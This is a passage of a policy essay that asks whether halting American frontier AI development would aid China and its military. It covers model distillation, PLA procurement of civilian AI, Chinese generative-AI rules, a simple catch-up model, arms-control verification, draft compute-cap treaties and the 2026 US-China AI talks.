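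Rivals also learn from the products that companies release. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way and scored about as well on many tests. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Anthropic had a reason to publicise this because it wants tighter controls on China, but training on a better model's answers is a well-known way to catch up cheaply.

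If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would eventually have nothing better to copy. They could still make their own discoveries, and DeepSeek has made several. American companies also publish less about their methods than they did in 2017, so a halt now would probably deprive rivals of less basic science than a halt would have then.

A halt could even speed rivals up by sending them customers and researchers. President Trump made this argument about data centres in November 2026, when he announced penalties for American companies that build them abroad. "If it's not this country, there's somebody else outside," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A government can penalise a company for building abroad, but it would find it harder to stop a Chinese-born researcher from going home if a pause ended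 her work in California.

### How China's armed forces get their AI

China's government has tried for years to get its army to buy civilian technology. In 2015, Xi Jinping raised military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian firms and research into military development, to a national strategy. Procurement records are better evidence of whether the policy works than its existence is.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied these records twice. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) identified 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchase records that the Chinese armed forces published in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The researchers estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

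*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers a larger sample of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, and about two-thirds of that group had been founded since 2010. The winners included iFlytek Digital, an offshoot of a voice-recognition company. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with long military ties were still among the biggest winners.

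Both studies count suppliers or contracts, so neither measures how much of its AI China's army gets from private companies. A start-up with two small contracts counts as one supplier, and so does a state conglomerate with dozens. The armed forces also keep their most sensitive purchases out of public notices, and those purchases probably go more often to state conglomerates. Still, the records make it hard to believe that China's army builds most of its AI in its own laboratories.

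Chinese military researchers have also used American models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to gather and process intelligence. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. The researchers trained their version further on only about 100,000 military dialogues and called it ChatBIT. Meta said its licence forbade military use, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Nobody has shown that Chinese soldiers used ChatBIT.

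DeepSeek's open-weight models have since become more popular with the Chinese military than Llama ever seems to have been. Reuters found a dozen tenders from military bodies in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February of that year, the state arms manufacturer Norinco showed a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. Tenders and a trade-show vehicle are weak evidence of what the army can do in a war, but they suggest that it gets its language models much as the Pentagon does, from companies that made them for other customers.

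American restrictions could indirectly slow the Chinese army's AI progress if the army's suppliers learn from American developers. But those suppliers do not need American permission to continue their work, so the army could keep getting AI from them even if American development halted.

### Chinese rules on generative AI

China regulates these suppliers fairly strictly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to use lawful training data, label generated content and uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before the public can use it. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions.

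The measures barely apply to the army. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. An army chatbot on a closed network fits that description. China's Data Security Law likewise leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

China, like the European Union, regulates AI companies but exempts its military. The Chinese military's adoption of AI grew after 2023, but the rules restrict what chatbots say more than how large a model a company may train, so China's experience is little evidence of what a halt to AI development would do.

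Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that China used its earlier crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies towards core technologies, including AI and driverless cars. If she is right, a government can restrict one part of a company's business to get more of what it wants from another. That supports Tabarrok's suspicions about governments, although a state that wants its companies to do more AI research is unlikely to cap their training runs.

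### How soon rivals would feel a halt

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers do not release the trained parameters. That gap gives a rough idea of how long rivals could keep learning from a leader that had stopped.

Suppose American companies stop training completely. Foreign developers of open-weight models continue at their old pace while there are better American models to learn from, so they catch up after four months. From then on they have only their own discoveries. If s is the share of their progress that came from the leader, then T months after the halt (for T above four) they have made

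4 + (1 − s)(T − 4)

months' worth of progress at the old rate. After two years, the results are:

| Share learned from the leader | Rival's progress | Progress lost to the halt | Lead over the halted companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | None | 20 months |
| 40% | 16 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |

Both sides can find support here. In the middle case, the halt sets the rival back eight months but still puts it a year ahead. The lead is smaller the more the rival depends on the leader, but it disappears only if the rival learned everything from the leader. A milder law would take longer to have either effect. If it slowed American companies by 40%, rivals would catch up after ten months.

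The four-month figure is only a rough guide. Epoch put the gap at about a year in 2024, so it can change quickly. The figure is also based on tests, and a model that copies another's answers may do better on tests than at unfamiliar work. In addition, not all open-weight models come from China. Scher and colleagues, who compared companies by country, estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up "around six months" into an American pause. A pause would affect China's army later than its companies, because the army also needs time to install what the companies make.

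Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that a lead this small isn't worth giving up safety rules for. That is a good argument for rules that delay development by a few weeks. But the small lead is also a reason to oppose a long halt, since a country only a few months ahead would lose its lead almost at once.

Chips may do more to hold China back. Its companies can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but not the best American chips, and the US Commerce Department recently restricted their access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably "many years behind". Trump thinks that if the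 United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves", KJZZ reports. China could eventually do so, but for the next few years a shortage of chips would keep Chinese companies from replacing all the research that American ones gave up.

### Checking a limit on both sides

Rival countries could agree to slow down together, but each would have to trust that the other's army was complying. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that how hard this is depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely to catch a violation if the uses look alike, but doing so reveals many secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widespread. Arms control is least likely when both problems occur.

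Limits on military uses of frontier AI would be hard to verify, because a data centre that trains a targeting system contains the same racks of chips as one that trains a shopping assistant. To tell them apart, an inspector might need to see the code or the data, which would also reveal to a rival how the targeting system worked. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* quotes Coe and Vaynman's point that transparency which proves compliance may also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

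Lamberth and Scharre think that banning all military AI is unworkable but that states might ban particular uses. Inspectors could examine a weapon's visible features, such as its size or payload, or governments could restrict computing hardware. The United States and the Soviet Union set a somewhat encouraging precedent by keeping several complicated treaties, though this was easier because only two countries had to agree. But states have mostly given up weapons they didn't value much. Chemical weapons are widely banned, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons are far more destructive.

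One-sided restraint has a worse record. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". His evidence comes from wartime, and a peacetime limit on AI training may be easier to keep.

An international cap on computing power would be easier to verify than a limit on what models are for, because inspectors would need to know only how much computing a training run used. But the cap would have to cover everyone. If armies were exempt, each side could train a forbidden model in a military data centre, and the other would have to inspect the centre's work to find out. Military exemptions like those common in domestic AI laws would therefore make an international limit much harder to verify.

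### What draft treaties say about armies

People who draft international limits on AI have mostly tried to bind governments as well as companies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. These treaties are mixed precedents for restraining armies, because the chemical convention bans the weapons for every member, while the nuclear treaty lets five states keep theirs.

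The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, has published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Under its first article, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reprints, each party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence "by any means" and must prevent such development within its borders. The article clearly binds the state itself, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill leaves it unclear whether the Pentagon counts as an "entity".

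Under the longer agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The Pentagon's planned secure data centres would exceed that limit thousands of times over, so they would presumably have to admit monitors. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first.

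The agreement would leave a lot of military AI unrestricted. Armies could keep using existing models, and training the small programs that guide drones takes far less computing than the lower threshold.

The agreement also restricts research, because algorithms keep improving. The computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. Without limits on research, a training run of 10^24 operations four years from now could match one 81 times as large today. Governments could then build dangerous models with fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

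Scher and colleagues list secret state-backed projects among the main ways their agreement could fail. They think large secret AI facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments see what is at stake. Intelligence agencies would look for them through chip sales, electricity use and whistleblowers. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the agreement's authors acknowledged that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. Possible penalties for cheating included sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure.

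A different proposal is for several countries to build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a project might have a larger lead over competitors than an American one, and so face less pressure to develop dangerous military applications. But it might fall behind because of bureaucracy, which would bring the pressure back. If China stayed out, the project could become one side of the race.

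### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The actual negotiations are far more modest. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue when Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. At the end of the visit, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They didn't agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calls an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

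The AI incident channel planned by the US and China would need domestic regulation to work. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to require major companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Here, rules for companies would help governments manage a military danger, because an AI agent's accidental break-in to a foreign network could look like an attack.

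On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology. They announced no major breakthrough, although the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would restrict or when they would begin.

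Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. The agreement goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and TechRadar notes that they still have to decide how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a list of targets in seconds is involved in the decision, so both armies could probably accept the principle without using any less AI.

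None of these arrangements limits how large a model anyone may train. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its results might be close to the most the two countries could agree to, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi should have another chance to put their guardrails in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
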